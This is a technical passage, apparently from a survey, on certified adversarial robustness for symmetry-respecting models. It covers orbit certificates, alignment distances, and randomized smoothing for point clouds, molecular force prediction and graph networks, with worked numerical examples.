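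The enlarged set can be infinitely larger than the original. For example, the positions of two points on a line form a pair of numbers, which is a single point in the plane. An L2 certificate covers a disc around this pair. Translating both points by the same amount moves the pair parallel to the diagonal, so for a translation-invariant classifier the disc extends to an infinite strip.

The later result of Schuchardt and colleagues extends this to equivariant models and adds a converse. If f is equivariant, then

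g⁻¹·f(g·x′) = g⁻¹·g·f(x′) = f(x′)

and g disappears from the definition. What remains is the ordinary condition that f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most δ whenever d(x, x′) ≤ ε. For a model with the task's symmetry, ordinary robustness and symmetry-aware robustness therefore coincide, with the same ε and δ.

Because of this equivalence, an existing proof that a graph network withstands three edge flips also proves that it withstands any change of edit distance up to three, even if the method was designed without isomorphism in mind. Likewise, if an equivariant model is not robust in the symmetry-aware sense, an ordinary perturbation of the same size breaks it, so an attacker gains nothing by also searching through the N! reorderings.

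The symmetric model still needs a certificate in the ordinary sense. According to Schuchardt and colleagues, as of 2023 the specialised methods for point clouds worked only for PointNet, and none existed for rotation-equivariant networks. Smoothing can provide the missing certificates if the added noise preserves the symmetry.

### Forty-two graphs from seven

The four-node path shows what the orbit theorem adds. Suppose a certificate proves that a classifier's label withstands any single edge flip. It covers the path and the six graphs that one flip can produce, seven labelled graphs in all. If the classifier is isomorphism-invariant, the certificate also covers every renumbering of these seven:

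| Structure | How it arises from the path | Labelled versions |
|---|---|---|
| Path on four nodes | no flip | 12 |
| Path on three nodes, one node apart | delete 12 or 34 | 12 |
| Two separate edges | delete 23 | 3 |
| Cycle on four nodes | insert 14 | 3 |
| Triangle with a fourth node attached | insert 13 or 24 | 12 |

The nodes of the path can be numbered in 24 ways, but reversing a numbering gives the same edges, so the path has 12 labelled versions. Counting the other structures in the same way brings the total to 42 of the 64 labelled graphs on four nodes. The remaining 22 need at least two edits. They include the star, in which one node is joined to the other three, and the triangle with a separate node. Both have three edges, like the path, but reaching either takes one deletion and one insertion.

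The increase from 7 to 42 somewhat overstates the gain. There are 11 graphs on four nodes up to renumbering, and the original seven already included all five structures in the table. Isomorphism invariance extends the certificate to every numbering of those five structures but adds no new ones. The orbit theorem does not settle whether invariance could also justify a larger radius and so bring in new structures.

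### Checking whether a certificate covers a given input

Checking whether an existing certificate for X covers an altered cloud X′ requires computing the distance between them. The ordinary L2 distance takes one subtraction and a sum of squares. The action-induced distance requires first finding the best alignment of the two clouds, and how hard that is depends on the group. Schuchardt and Günnemann work through the cases for point clouds.

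To account for translations, it is enough to subtract the average from each column of X′ − X and measure what is left, because the best shift makes the centres of the two clouds coincide.

For rotations, one computes the singular value decomposition X′ᵀX = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with non-negative entries. The matrix X′ᵀX is only 3 × 3 for clouds in space, however many points they have. If the group contains reflections, the best orthogonal matrix is VUᵀ. If it contains only rotations and VUᵀ has determinant −1, one first flips the sign of the column of V that corresponds to the smallest diagonal entry of S. Including reflections can change the distance a lot. For example, mirroring four numbered points at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the horizontal axis exchanges the last two. A reflection brings the distance to zero, but the best rotation is the identity,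 which leaves it at 2.83. When the group includes both translations and rotations, one centres the two clouds before finding the rotation.

For permutations, measuring the perturbation means pairing each point of X′ with a point of X so that the sum of squared distances is as small as possible. Repeatedly matching the closest remaining pair can miss the smallest sum. If X has points at 0 and 3 on a line and X′ has points at 2 and 5, this method pairs 3 with 2 first, which leaves 0 with 5, for a sum of 1 + 25 = 26. Pairing 0 with 2 and 3 with 5 gives 4 + 4 = 8. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. For 1,024 points, it takes on the order of a billion steps, which is feasible, whereas trying every order is not.

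Minimizing the distance over permutations and rotations together is much harder. The singular value decomposition gives the rotation if the correct pairing is known, and the Hungarian algorithm gives the pairing if the rotation is known, but no efficient exact method is known for finding both at once. An approximate alignment can still show that the certificate covers X′, because if it brings X′ within the certified radius, the best alignment does too. If the approximate alignment leaves a distance above the radius, X′ may or may not be covered.

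Distances between graphs are harder to compute than distances between point clouds. The Hungarian algorithm works for point clouds because the distance between two matched points doesn't depend on how the other points are matched. It doesn't apply to graphs, because an edge fits only if both of its ends are matched to the right nodes, so the choices depend on each other. Deciding whether the edit distance between two graphs is below a given number is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large graphs. But as with point clouds, a single numbering that brings two graphs within the certified number of edits is enough to prove that the certificate applies.

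### Why issuing the certificate is no harder than before

Issuing a certificate doesn't require computing any of these alignments. If a smoothed classifier is invariant to reordering, rotation and translation, and the votes give the L2 radius of 0.42 from the earlier example, the orbit theorem extends the guarantee to every cloud within registration distance 0.42. The proof uses the existence of an aligning transformation for each of these clouds, but nobody has to find it. In the graph example, checking the path and its six neighbours is enough to certify all 42 graphs without listing the other 35.

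The network classifies a new input without aligning it to another graph, because it returns the same output for every numbering. Its predictions can also give a lower bound on edit distance, which is hard to compute. If a certificate proves that a graph keeps its label within edit distance k, and the network gives a second graph a different label, then the edit distance between the two is greater than k. For a probabilistic certificate, this holds only with the stated confidence.

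One could instead certify a model against a quantity that is easier to compute than the edit distance. Schuchardt and colleagues argue that using a symmetric model is better, because a relaxed distance admits more perturbations than necessary and so weakens the guarantee.

### When the assumed symmetry is wrong

The guarantee is only useful if the group matches the task, and choosing the group requires knowledge of the task. Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of images under rotation. A rotation-invariant distance makes sense for outlining cell nuclei, which have no correct way up, but for handwritten digits it would treat a 6 and a 9 as nearly the same input.

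The appropriate symmetry group can depend on the property being predicted, even when the data are the same. Many molecules, for example, have left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images that no rotation can turn into each other. One form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, so a network that predicts smell should be invariant to rotations but not reflections. An isolated molecule has practically the same energy as its mirror image, so a network that predicts energy can be invariant to reflections too. The registration distance defined above includes only rotations, translations and reorderings, so the distance between the two forms is positive.

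If a model has more symmetry than the task, the orbit theorem still holds, but it can certify errors. A reflection-invariant smell classifier that correctly labels one form of carvone must give the same label to its mirror image, which smells different, and a certificate for the first form also covers the second. If the test set contains only one form, certified accuracy does not reveal the problem, and the model may look both accurate and robust.

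A model with too little symmetry causes the opposite problem. Its ordinary certificates are valid but don't extend to the orbits. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that for some tasks the most accurate models, such as vision transformers for images, are not equivariant. Others are equivariant in principle but lose the property when a square image is rotated by anything other than a multiple of a quarter turn, because the rotation requires interpolating between pixels. The orbit theorem gives no guarantee for an almost invariant network, because the network might change its label on some rotated copy. Schuchardt and colleagues leave certifying such models to future work.

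### When the label ought to change

Even with the right symmetry group, some small perturbations should change the answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph contains a cycle, which doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. The four-node path has no cycle, but adding any of its three missing edges creates one. If a classifier's correct answer on the path were certified against one edge flip, the classifier would be wrong on 15 of the 42 graphs covered by the certificate: the 12 triangles with an attached node and the 3 four-node cycles. A correct classifier could never obtain this certificate, so its certified accuracy at one edit would be lower even though it makes no mistakes.

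Ordinary robustness has the same weakness, and the action-induced distance doesn't remove it. From the symmetry, we know how the correct answer behaves within an orbit, but not how it changes between neighbouring orbits. Some researchers have tried to include the true label in the definition of robustness. However, as Schuchardt and colleagues note, the true label of a perturbed input is usually unknown, so experiments have had to rely on simple artificial data or human judgements of the altered inputs. For graphs, the practical response is to keep the budget small and set the cost of each kind of edit according to how likely it is to change the meaning. In the cycle example, an infinite cost for insertions would leave only deletions, which can never create a cycle.

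### Does built-in invariance make a model more robust?

The equivalence result establishes only what a given certified radius means once the model has the right symmetry, so it does not imply that symmetric models have larger certified radii. Whether invariance makes a network more or less sensitive to other perturbations is an empirical question, and the studies have conflicting results.

Schuchardt and Günnemann cite two experiments on image classifiers that suggest a trade-off between robustness to small pixel changes and robustness to transformations such as rotation. Training on data meant to improve either one reduced the other. But these networks had to learn invariance from examples, so the experiments don't show what happens when the architecture guarantees it. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 paper by Singla and colleagues, studies built-in invariance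 directly and reaches the conclusion in its title.

Shift invariance could make a classifier less robust. In a simple example, 28 × 28-pixel images are grey (value 0) except for one dot, which is white (1) or black (−1), and shifts wrap around at the edges. A linear classifier that uses only the pixel with the dot changes its answer after a perturbation of L2 norm 1. A shift-invariant linear classifier must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the total brightness, which is 1 or −1. An attacker can cancel this total by changing each of the 784 pixels by 1/784, a perturbation with an L2 norm of only 1/28, or about 0.036.

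However, the comparison depends on how one measures robustness. If the dot may appear anywhere, the single-pixel classifier fails when the image shifts, and a shifted image is at action-induced distance zero from the original. This classifier therefore has no robustness in the symmetry-aware sense, while the sum still has a robustness of 0.036. Shift invariance alone does not make a classifier this fragile. A nonlinear rule could find the pixel furthest from grey and report its colour. To fool it, an attacker has to fade the dot to half strength and add an equally strong dot of the other colour elsewhere, a perturbation of about 0.71. The sum is fragile because it is both invariant and linear, and a richer invariant model can avoid most of this fragility.

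*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable recent evidence. It tests image networks built from convolutions that are equivariant to quarter turns, changes of scale or both. The two attacks are standard: FGSM takes one step in the direction that most increases the error, and PGD takes many smaller steps. A ten-layer network that was equivariant to quarter turns throughout, and trained without adversarial examples, came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on them, which is the standard defence. With PGD perturbations of size 0.01, the equivariant network classified 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 67.0% for the ordinary network. At size 0.05, the figures were 37.8% and 42.1%.

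In the same study, whether added symmetry helped depended on the kind of symmetry and on the test images. Among the networks that mixed ordinary and equivariant layers, the one with both a rotation branch and a scale branch resisted attacks best on clean CIFAR-10 images. On images that were also corrupted by blur, fog, noise or other damage, its average accuracy at attack size 0.01 was 3.0%, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network and 13.6% for a network with only the rotation branch.

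Wang and colleagues show that, for transformations that preserve distances, an equivariant network is equally sensitive at every symmetric copy of an input, but this doesn't limit how sensitive it is. The brightness sum in the dot example has the same property, and a tiny perturbation defeats it wherever the dot is. Wang and colleagues also describe their networks as having tighter certified bounds, but they use CLEVER, which estimates from data how quickly the network's scores can change near an input. If the estimate is too low, the resulting radius is too large, so CLEVER doesn't provide certificates in the sense used here.

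## Noise-based certificates for point sets, molecules and graphs

Smoothing can certify any model that can be run, but the added noise may break the symmetry that the orbit theorem requires. Suppose a base classifier gives every rotated copy of an object the same label. If the noise is stronger in some directions than others, rotating the object produces a different mix of noisy copies, whose majority label may also differ. The certified radius still holds for ordinary perturbations but no longer extends to the orbit.

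Schuchardt and colleagues proved that a smoothed model keeps the symmetry of its base model if two conditions hold for every g in the group:

- The noisy copies of g·x have the same distribution as the noisy copies of x after g transforms each of them.
- If g transforms every noisy output, the rule that combines the outputs returns the old prediction transformed by g.

An equivariant network that predicts the forces in a molecule illustrates why these conditions are enough. By the first condition, rotating the molecule rotates the distribution of noisy copies. The network's outputs then all rotate too, and by the second condition so does the combined prediction. An invariant classifier meets the second condition automatically, because g does not change the labels.

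The symmetry is exact only for the ideal smoothed model. With finitely many samples, two runs can disagree even on the same input, and the certificate's confidence level has to account for that.

### Noise that respects the symmetry

Isotropic Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so its density depends only on the L2 distance between the noisy cloud and the original. Reordering, rotating, reflecting or translating both clouds in the same way does not change this distance, so the noise preserves all four symmetries.

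Other kinds of noise give certificates for other distances. For example, independent uniform or Laplace noise on every coordinate suits the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes. Such noise preserves invariance to reordering, because every point receives the same kind of noise, and to translation, but generally not to rotation. Uniform noise, for instance, fills a cube around each point, and rotating the cube changes the directions in which its corners point.

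Adding noise can break a classifier's symmetry. Suppose a camera measures heights exactly but makes horizontal errors, and we imitate it by shifting a point horizontally by a uniformly random amount u between −2 and 2. The base classifier labels a point "far" if it lies more than 3.1 from the origin, so rotations about the origin do not affect its output. For the point (3, 0), the noisy distance is uniformly distributed between 1 and 5, so 47.5% of the votes are "far" and the smoothed classifier returns "near". A quarter turn moves the point to (0, 3), where the noisy distance is √(9 + u²). This exceeds 3.1 when |u| > 0.78, which happens 61% of the time, so the smoothed classifier now returns "far".

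For graphs, the usual noise flips each entry of the adjacency matrix with a probability that depends only on whether the entry is 0 or 1. Renaming the nodes moves the entries without changing their values, so isomorphic graphs produce the same distribution of noisy graphs, up to the names of the nodes.

### Combining the noisy outputs

| Rule | Prediction | Output symmetries preserved |
|---|---|---|
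| Majority vote | The most frequent label | Reorderings |
| Mean | The average output | Reorderings, rotations, reflections, translations, scaling |
| Median | The middle value of each coordinate | Reorderings, shifting or scaling individual coordinates |
| Center smoothing | The centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs | Every transformation that preserves distances between outputs |

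Majority voting suits classification, including node classification in graphs, with a separate vote for each node. Forces are vectors, so they need one of the other rules. The mean force rotates with the molecule, but certifying it requires known bounds on the outputs, because a rare but very large output could move the mean arbitrarily far.

The coordinate-wise median copes with such outliers but does not always rotate with the outputs. Suppose the noisy outputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), all equally likely. Their median is (0, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives approximately (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0). The median is now about (0, 0.71), although it should still be (0, 0) because the rotation leaves the origin fixed.

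Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021, avoids both problems. Its certificate bounds how far a perturbation of the input can move the prediction. In the basic argument, let c be the prediction for the original input, and choose R so that the ball of radius R around c holds more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs. By the Gaussian bound, this ball still holds more than half of the outputs after a perturbation of size ε. The new prediction is the centre of the smallest ball that holds half of the new outputs, and the radius of that ball is at most R because the ball around c also holds at least half of them. Since one ball holds half of the new outputs and the other holds more than half, the two must overlap, so their centres, which are the two predictions, are at most 2R apart.

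For ε = σ, the ball around c must contain about 84% of the outputs, and for ε = 2σ about 98%, so the certified change in the prediction depends on how widely the base model's outputs scatter under noise.

### Point clouds with reordered points

Schuchardt and colleagues tested Gaussian smoothing with majority voting on ModelNet40. They smoothed PointNet and DGCNN, a network that repeatedly links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and combines their features. Both networks are permutation-invariant but not rotation-invariant, so the certificates apply to the correspondence distance, which is the L2 distance between two point sets under the pairing of points that minimises it. They used 2,468 test objects with 1,024 points each, scaled to fit in a sphere of radius 1. For each object, they used 1,000 noisy copies to choose the label and 10,000 more to compute the certificate at 99.9% confidence.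 They trained each network five times, with the same noise as in the test.

With σ = 0.2, both smoothed networks classified more than 80% of the objects correctly, and DGCNN had clearly higher certified accuracy. The gap in certified accuracy depended on the noise level. With σ = 0.05, ordinary accuracy was 88% for PointNet and 90.4% for DGCNN, and their certified accuracies were almost identical for most distances. With σ = 0.25, ordinary accuracy fell to 75.5% for PointNet and 79.9% for DGCNN, and DGCNN's certified accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points higher.

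The number of samples limits the radii in this experiment. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only about 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ, or 0.64 for σ = 0.2. If a perturbation of that size is spread evenly over the cloud, each point moves by 0.02, or 1% of the sphere's diameter.

### Forces on the atoms of a molecule

Schuchardt and colleagues provided the first certificates for a rotation-equivariant model by applying Gaussian noise and center smoothing to DimeNet++, a network that predicts the forces on atoms. They used MD17, which consists of eight datasets, each containing many spatial configurations of one molecule. For each molecule, they trained on 1,000 configurations and certified 1,000 others with 99% confidence. Because the model is equivariant to reordering, rotation and translation, the guarantees hold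 for the registration distance.

The noise had a standard deviation of 1 femtometre (fm), and the certificates covered perturbations of up to 2 fm. The average certified changes in the forces were 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average test errors, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. The certificates were intended for measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps rather than deliberate attacks.

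But 2 fm is only slightly more than the width of a proton, and a typical chemical bond is about 100,000 fm long. In further tests with noise of 10 and 100 fm, the certified force changes grew roughly in proportion to the noise. If they grew exactly in proportion, the certified changes at 100 fm would be about 8 to 50 times the test errors, for perturbations of only about a thousandth of a bond length. Some change is legitimate because the true forces also change when atoms move. The experiment shows that the method works for an equivariant model, but not that the predictions are stable over distances that matter in chemistry.

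A more accurate model can have weaker certified stability. SphereNet had lower test errors than SchNet (0.45 to 1.4 against 0.51 to 1.89 kcal/mol/Å), but its average certified changes were larger (0.35 to 1.61 against 0.04 to 0.12).

### Adding and deleting edges at different rates

Gaussian noise does not suit graphs, because an edge either exists or doesn't. The obvious replacement is to flip every entry of the adjacency matrix with the same probability, but this fails on large graphs because most possible edges are absent, so most flips add false edges. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 scientific papers with about six neighbours each on average. Flipping each entry with a probability of only 1% would add about 28 false neighbours per paper.

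Sparsity-aware smoothing deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each missing edge with probability p₊, so it can delete most of the edges while adding few.

To derive the certificate, suppose an attacker adds a single edge. The table gives the probability that a noisy copy contains this edge, depending on the graph from which the noise starts:

| Noisy copy | From the clean graph | From the attacked graph |
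|---|---|---|
| Has the edge | p₊ | 1 − p₋ |
| Lacks the edge | 1 − p₊ | p₋ |

All other entries start with the same values in both graphs, so their probabilities cancel when we compare the two columns. The ratio of the clean probability to the attacked one is therefore p₊/(1 − p₋) for every noisy graph that has the edge and (1 − p₊)/p₋ for every noisy graph that lacks it. This divides all noisy graphs into two regions, each with a constant likelihood ratio.

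Now suppose the attacker adds a edges and deletes d. Let q be the number of altered entries at which a noisy graph differs from the clean graph. The ratio becomes

(p₊/(1 − p₋))^(q − d) × (p₋/(1 − p₊))^(q − a)

It depends on the noisy graph only through q, which runs from 0 to a + d, so there are a + d + 1 regions.

As with Gaussian noise, we imagine an opponent who may design the base classifier but must give the winning label y its observed probability around the clean graph. The opponent withholds y first from the regions that are rare around the clean graph and common around the attacked one. With p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.8, two added edges produce these regions:

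| Added edges present in the noisy copy | Clean graph | Attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 64% |
| One | 0.2% | 32% |
| Both | 0.0001% | 4% |

If y has probability 90%, the opponent can withhold it from 10% of the noisy copies of the clean graph. Withholding it from the last two regions accounts for 0.2% of the copies and removes 36% of the votes around the attacked graph. The remaining 9.8% comes from the first region and removes another 6.3% of the votes. The label keeps 57.7%, which is more than half, so the certificate covers two added edges. With a third added edge, its share could fall below half, to 46.2%.

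The same vote certifies the prediction against seven edge deletions. A noisy copy of the clean graph already lacks each of that graph's edges with probability 0.8, so deleting an edge changes the distribution of noisy copies much less than adding one does.

### Why the calculation doesn't depend on graph size

The two-edge example needs three regions regardless of the graph's size. An earlier certificate by Lee and colleagues (2019) divided the possible noisy inputs differently, and the number of regions could grow with the square of the input size. The adjacency matrix of a graph with n nodes has n² entries, so that certificate could need about n⁴ regions, or 6 × 10¹³ for Cora-ML.

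Bojchevski and colleagues also extended their method to data whose entries can take more than two values, and compared it with the older calculation on ImageNet. With equal flip probabilities, both certified 54% of the images against changes to one value and 18% against changes to seven. The older calculation took four days, and the new one took 2.5 milliseconds.

These times exclude collecting the votes, which requires running the network on every noisy graph and takes longer for larger graphs. The whole procedure took just under 25 minutes for the test nodes of Cora-ML.

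### Certificates for papers and molecules

Bojchevski and colleagues evaluated three graph networks on Cora-ML, using a million noisy copies and 99% confidence. The task was to predict the subject of each paper from its citations and the words in its abstract. The clearest numbers concern changes to the words, which the network receives as a list of zeros and ones. The table shows the largest certified number of changes for GCN, a standard message-passing network, averaged over the nodes:

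| Noise on the words | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities of 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Separate probabilities clearly help. The last row also shows a limit that applies to every network. If the noise never adds words, a noisy copy of the attacked input contains none of the *a* added words with probability 0.8ᵃ. This is 51% for three additions and 41% for four, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify four.

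Robustness was harder to certify against changes to the citations than against changes to the words, and hardest against added citations. GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, did best when the words changed, while APPNP, which spreads predictions through the graph, did best when the citations changed. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the networks was really robust, especially to changes in the graph.

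A certificate against deletions can also protect against added edges if the attack has already happened. Suppose someone added three false citations to a graph before we received it. Deleting them would restore the clean graph, so if the prediction for the received graph is certified against three deletions, the clean graph has the same prediction.

Schuchardt and colleagues used the same noise to certify a GCN against weighted edits on Cora-ML. Raising the weight of an insertion, so that a given budget allowed fewer of them, increased certified accuracy considerably, while raising the weight of a deletion had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that insertions change predictions more effectively, which agrees with earlier studies of attacks. However, they used p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.8, the values in the example above, where a 90% vote covers seven deletions but only two insertions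 for any network. The choice of noise therefore explains at least part of the difference.

Sparsity-aware smoothing was also the first method to certify classifiers of whole graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues applied it to GIN, another message-passing network, on MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. With p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.4, they certified a high share of the graphs against both added and deleted bonds. Such strong noise is possible because the graphs are small, but it changes them drastically. A molecule with 20 atoms and 20 bonds would keep about 12 bonds and gain about 34 false ones. The network presumably relies on features that survive the noise, such as the number and types of atoms. The reported share is not a certified accuracy, because it includes stable but wrong predictions.

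### Intercepting messages from attacked nodes

The certificates described so far treat the network as a black box, so they assume that a change far from the target node could be as harmful as one next to it. In a message-passing network, a change can only reach the target along a path of edges. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to certify robustness against an attacker who controls several nodes and can replace all their features.

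One method deletes each edge with probability p_d and masks all of a node's features with probability p_a. If no message from an attacked node reaches the target node, the attack does not change the prediction on that noisy copy of the graph. Let Δ be the probability that at least one such message reaches it. The attack can change the probability of any label by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if the winning label's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2Δ.

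If an attacked node has a single path of k edges to the target, its features reach the target with probability (1 − p_d)ᵏ(1 − p_a). With p_d = 0.5 and p_a = 0.8, this probability is 0.1 for a direct neighbour and 0.05 for a node two edges away. The target's own features need no edge, so their probability is 0.2. If the top two labels have 80% and 10% of the votes, the prediction is certified when Δ is below 0.35. This condition holds for an attacker who controls four neighbours, eight nodes at distance two, or the target and one neighbour.

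Real graphs often have several overlapping paths between two nodes, which makes Δ hard to compute exactly, so Scholten and colleagues use an upper bound that treats the paths as independent. Removing some edges permanently before training reduces the number of paths and improves the certificates.

Message interception took 17 seconds on Cora-ML, compared with up to 25 minutes for sparsity-aware smoothing, because it requires far fewer samples. But the two certificates cover different attacks. Message interception allows unlimited changes to a node's features but assumes that the attacker does not change the edges, since new edges could create any number of new paths.

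### Adding noise to only some of the nodes

Masking discards all of a node's features, which is wasteful if the attacker can change them only slightly. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, a 2023 paper from the same group, instead selects a random subset of the nodes and adds noise only to their features. This suits threat models in which the attacker can alter a few nodes by a limited amount.

The certificate follows from the Gaussian bound. Suppose the method selects each node with probability s, and the attacker changes r nodes by a total L2 distance of ε. With probability sʳ, the selection includes all r attacked nodes, and the noise can hide the change. Otherwise, at least one altered node is visible without noise, and we must assume that the attacker wins. If the label has probability p around the clean graph, its probability among the favourable selections is at least (p − 1 + sʳ)/sʳ.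 After the attack, the overall probability of the label is at least

sʳ × Φ( Φ⁻¹((p − 1 + sʳ)/sʳ) − ε/σ )

With p = 0.95, s = 0.9 and one attacked node, this stays above one half for ε up to about 1.45σ. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing would allow 1.64σ with the same p, but hierarchical smoothing leaves a tenth of the nodes untouched, so p may be higher or the network may tolerate a larger σ. For seven or more attacked nodes, sʳ is below one half, so no certificate is possible with this s.

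Both methods treat all nodes alike, so they preserve graph isomorphism. Neither certifies against added edges.

### Why the radii stay at a few edges

Certifying robustness to added edges requires noise that adds edges, and in a large graph even a tiny p₊ adds many. With p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.8, an average paper in Cora-ML keeps about one of its six neighbours and gains nearly three false ones. Stronger noise would certify robustness to more edits if the vote stayed the same, but it would also leave the network less real information to vote on.

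Some of the fragility is probably real, since Bojchevski and colleagues point out that most nodes have few neighbours, so an attacker can change a prediction by linking the node to a few nodes of another class. But the proof is also conservative, because it assumes the worst base classifier consistent with the observed votes. In the example, that classifier does not predict the label whenever a particular pair of nodes is joined. An isomorphism-invariant network cannot identify the pair by the nodes' index numbers, although it might recognise the two nodes by their features or surroundings.

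Attacks could in principle show how pessimistic these certificates are, since a successful attack gives an upper limit on robustness. But most attacks target an ordinary network, while the certificates apply to its smoothed version. For example, when Schuchardt and colleagues attacked PointNet and a GCN, they first removed the smoothing from PointNet and used a single gradient step. The distance at which such an attack succeeds is not an upper limit on the smoothed classifier's robustness.

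A fair comparison would attack the majority vote itself. This is hard for graphs because the usual gradient methods make small continuous changes, while an edge can only be added or removed. In 2020, Bojchevski and colleagues left finding effective attacks on their smoothed classifiers to future work. For images, Zargarbashi and colleagues used PGD-RS, an attack designed to break randomized smoothing, to check a kind of certificate that takes less computation. The rate of wrong approvals stayed below the guaranteed limit. This supports the guarantee but does not explain the gap for graphs, to which weak attacks, pessimistic proofs and truly fragile predictions could all contribute.

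### The cost of sampling

Certifying a large radius requires many samples, and the network must run once for each sample. On ModelNet40, certifying one object with 11,000 samples took about 2 seconds for PointNet and 15 seconds for DGCNN, even though DGCNN ran on a much faster graphics processor. DimeNet++ took about 38 seconds per molecular configuration.

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose replacing most of this work with a proxy certificate. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the network and approves the prediction if the network's score for the label exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration inputs from the same source as the future clean inputs. They first run the slower certificate on these inputs to find the ones it cannot certify, since only those could be wrongly approved. They then set the threshold to the lowest value at which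 the proxy approves few enough of those inputs.

The error rate permitted on the calibration inputs must be lower than the promised rate, because an attacker may move a future input so that the proxy is more likely to approve it. For a promised error rate of 5% with σ = 0.5, the Gaussian bound lowers the permitted rate to 2.7% at radius 0.14 and to 0.4% at radius 0.5. At radius 0.75 it is 0.08%, which would take about 1,200 calibration inputs to establish. With at most 500, the basic method cannot certify anything at that radius.

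On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy had a certified accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. At radius 0.5, the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. Deciding whether to approve an input takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, but finding the majority label still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. Another option is to run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. This certified 72.4% of the images at radius 0.14, slightly more than full smoothing, with an average of 829 runs.

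In exchange, the proxy provides no guarantee for individual inputs. An ordinary smoothing certificate is wrong about a given input only if the sampling was unlucky, and more samples can make that as unlikely as desired. The proxy guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will have a prediction that an attack has changed and the proxy has approved. These errors may be concentrated in one class or one kind of input. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not choose which clean inputs arrive, so an attacker who can pick the most vulnerable ones may succeed far more than 5% of the time.

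Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the proxy on images and text. The text experiment is closer to graphs because its perturbations are discrete. With one inserted word or word fragment, certified accuracy was 66.3% for the proxy and 84.7% for the full certificate. With four insertions, these fell to 10.3% and 38.2%. The method does not depend on the type of data, so it should also work for a permutation-invariant network with suitable noise. The average guarantee would then include reordered inputs. Predicting the nodes of a single graph would be harder, because one false edge can affect many predictions, including those for the calibration nodes.

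## Tight certificates for rotations, reflections and permutations

The worst case in the Gaussian proof is a classifier with a flat boundary, which a symmetric network usually cannot have. Schuchardt and Günnemann restricted the worst case to invariant classifiers and derived a tight certificate, the strongest guarantee that follows from the vote share and the invariance alone. For rotations it is provably stronger than the orbit-based certificate, but it certified nothing extra on real point clouds. They did not derive it for reflections, permutations or graph relabellings.

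### An opponent restricted to symmetric classifiers

Our own example shows the effect. The input is a single number, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the base classifier gives z and −z the same label. When the clean input is 0, the base classifier assigns the label y to 80% of the noisy samples. An attacker then changes the input to 1.

Without the symmetry, the worst-case classifier assigns y to all noisy values around 0 except the 20% above 0.84. Noisy values around 1 fall below 0.84 with probability Φ(0.84 − 1) ≈ 0.44, so y may lose its majority. The orbit-based certificate gives the same bound, because flipping the sign of 1 gives −1, which is just as far from 0.

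If the opponent must treat z and −z alike, its best strategy is to withhold y from both tails, below −1.28 and above 1.28. Each tail holds 10% of the noisy values around 0, but the noise around 1 rarely reaches the left tail, so withholding y there barely lowers its probability around 1. The noise around 1 falls between −1.28 and 1.28 with probability 0.60, so y keeps its majority and the prediction is certified. Using the symmetry raises the largest change we can certify from 0.84 to 1.27.

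### Averaging over the group

An opponent restricted to invariant classifiers is really labelling orbits, so we need to know how often the noise lands in each orbit, starting from the clean input X and from the perturbed input X′. Schuchardt and Günnemann compute this in three steps:

1. They choose one representative of each orbit. For translations, they shift the cloud until its first point lies at the origin. For rotations in the plane, they turn it until the first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. In space, they also turn it about that axis until the second point lies in a fixed half-plane.
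2. They integrate the Gaussian noise density over the group, which gives the probability density of the representatives.
3. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the two resulting densities, one for X and one for X′.

The worst invariant classifier turns out to depend on the integral

β_X(Z) = ∫ exp( ⟨t·Z, X⟩ / σ² ) dη(t)

over all transformations t in the group. Here η is the Haar measure, which weights all parts of the group evenly. For rotations in the plane, it gives every range of 10 degrees the same weight. The exponential is large when t·Z resembles X, so β_X(Z) measures how well Z matches X over all its possible positions. The worst classifier assigns y to Z when

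β_X′(Z) / β_X(Z) ≤ κ

and some other label otherwise. The threshold κ is the value at which y has probability p around X. If this classifier still returns y with probability above one half around X′, then so does every other invariant classifier with the same vote share, including the real network.

Averaging a function over a group is also a standard way to build invariant networks. Schuchardt and Günnemann remark that here the averaging follows from the invariance constraint alone.

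### Translations gain nothing, rotations gain something

For translation invariance, the integral has a simple solution. The lowest possible probability of y around X′ is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ − Δ̄‖/σ )

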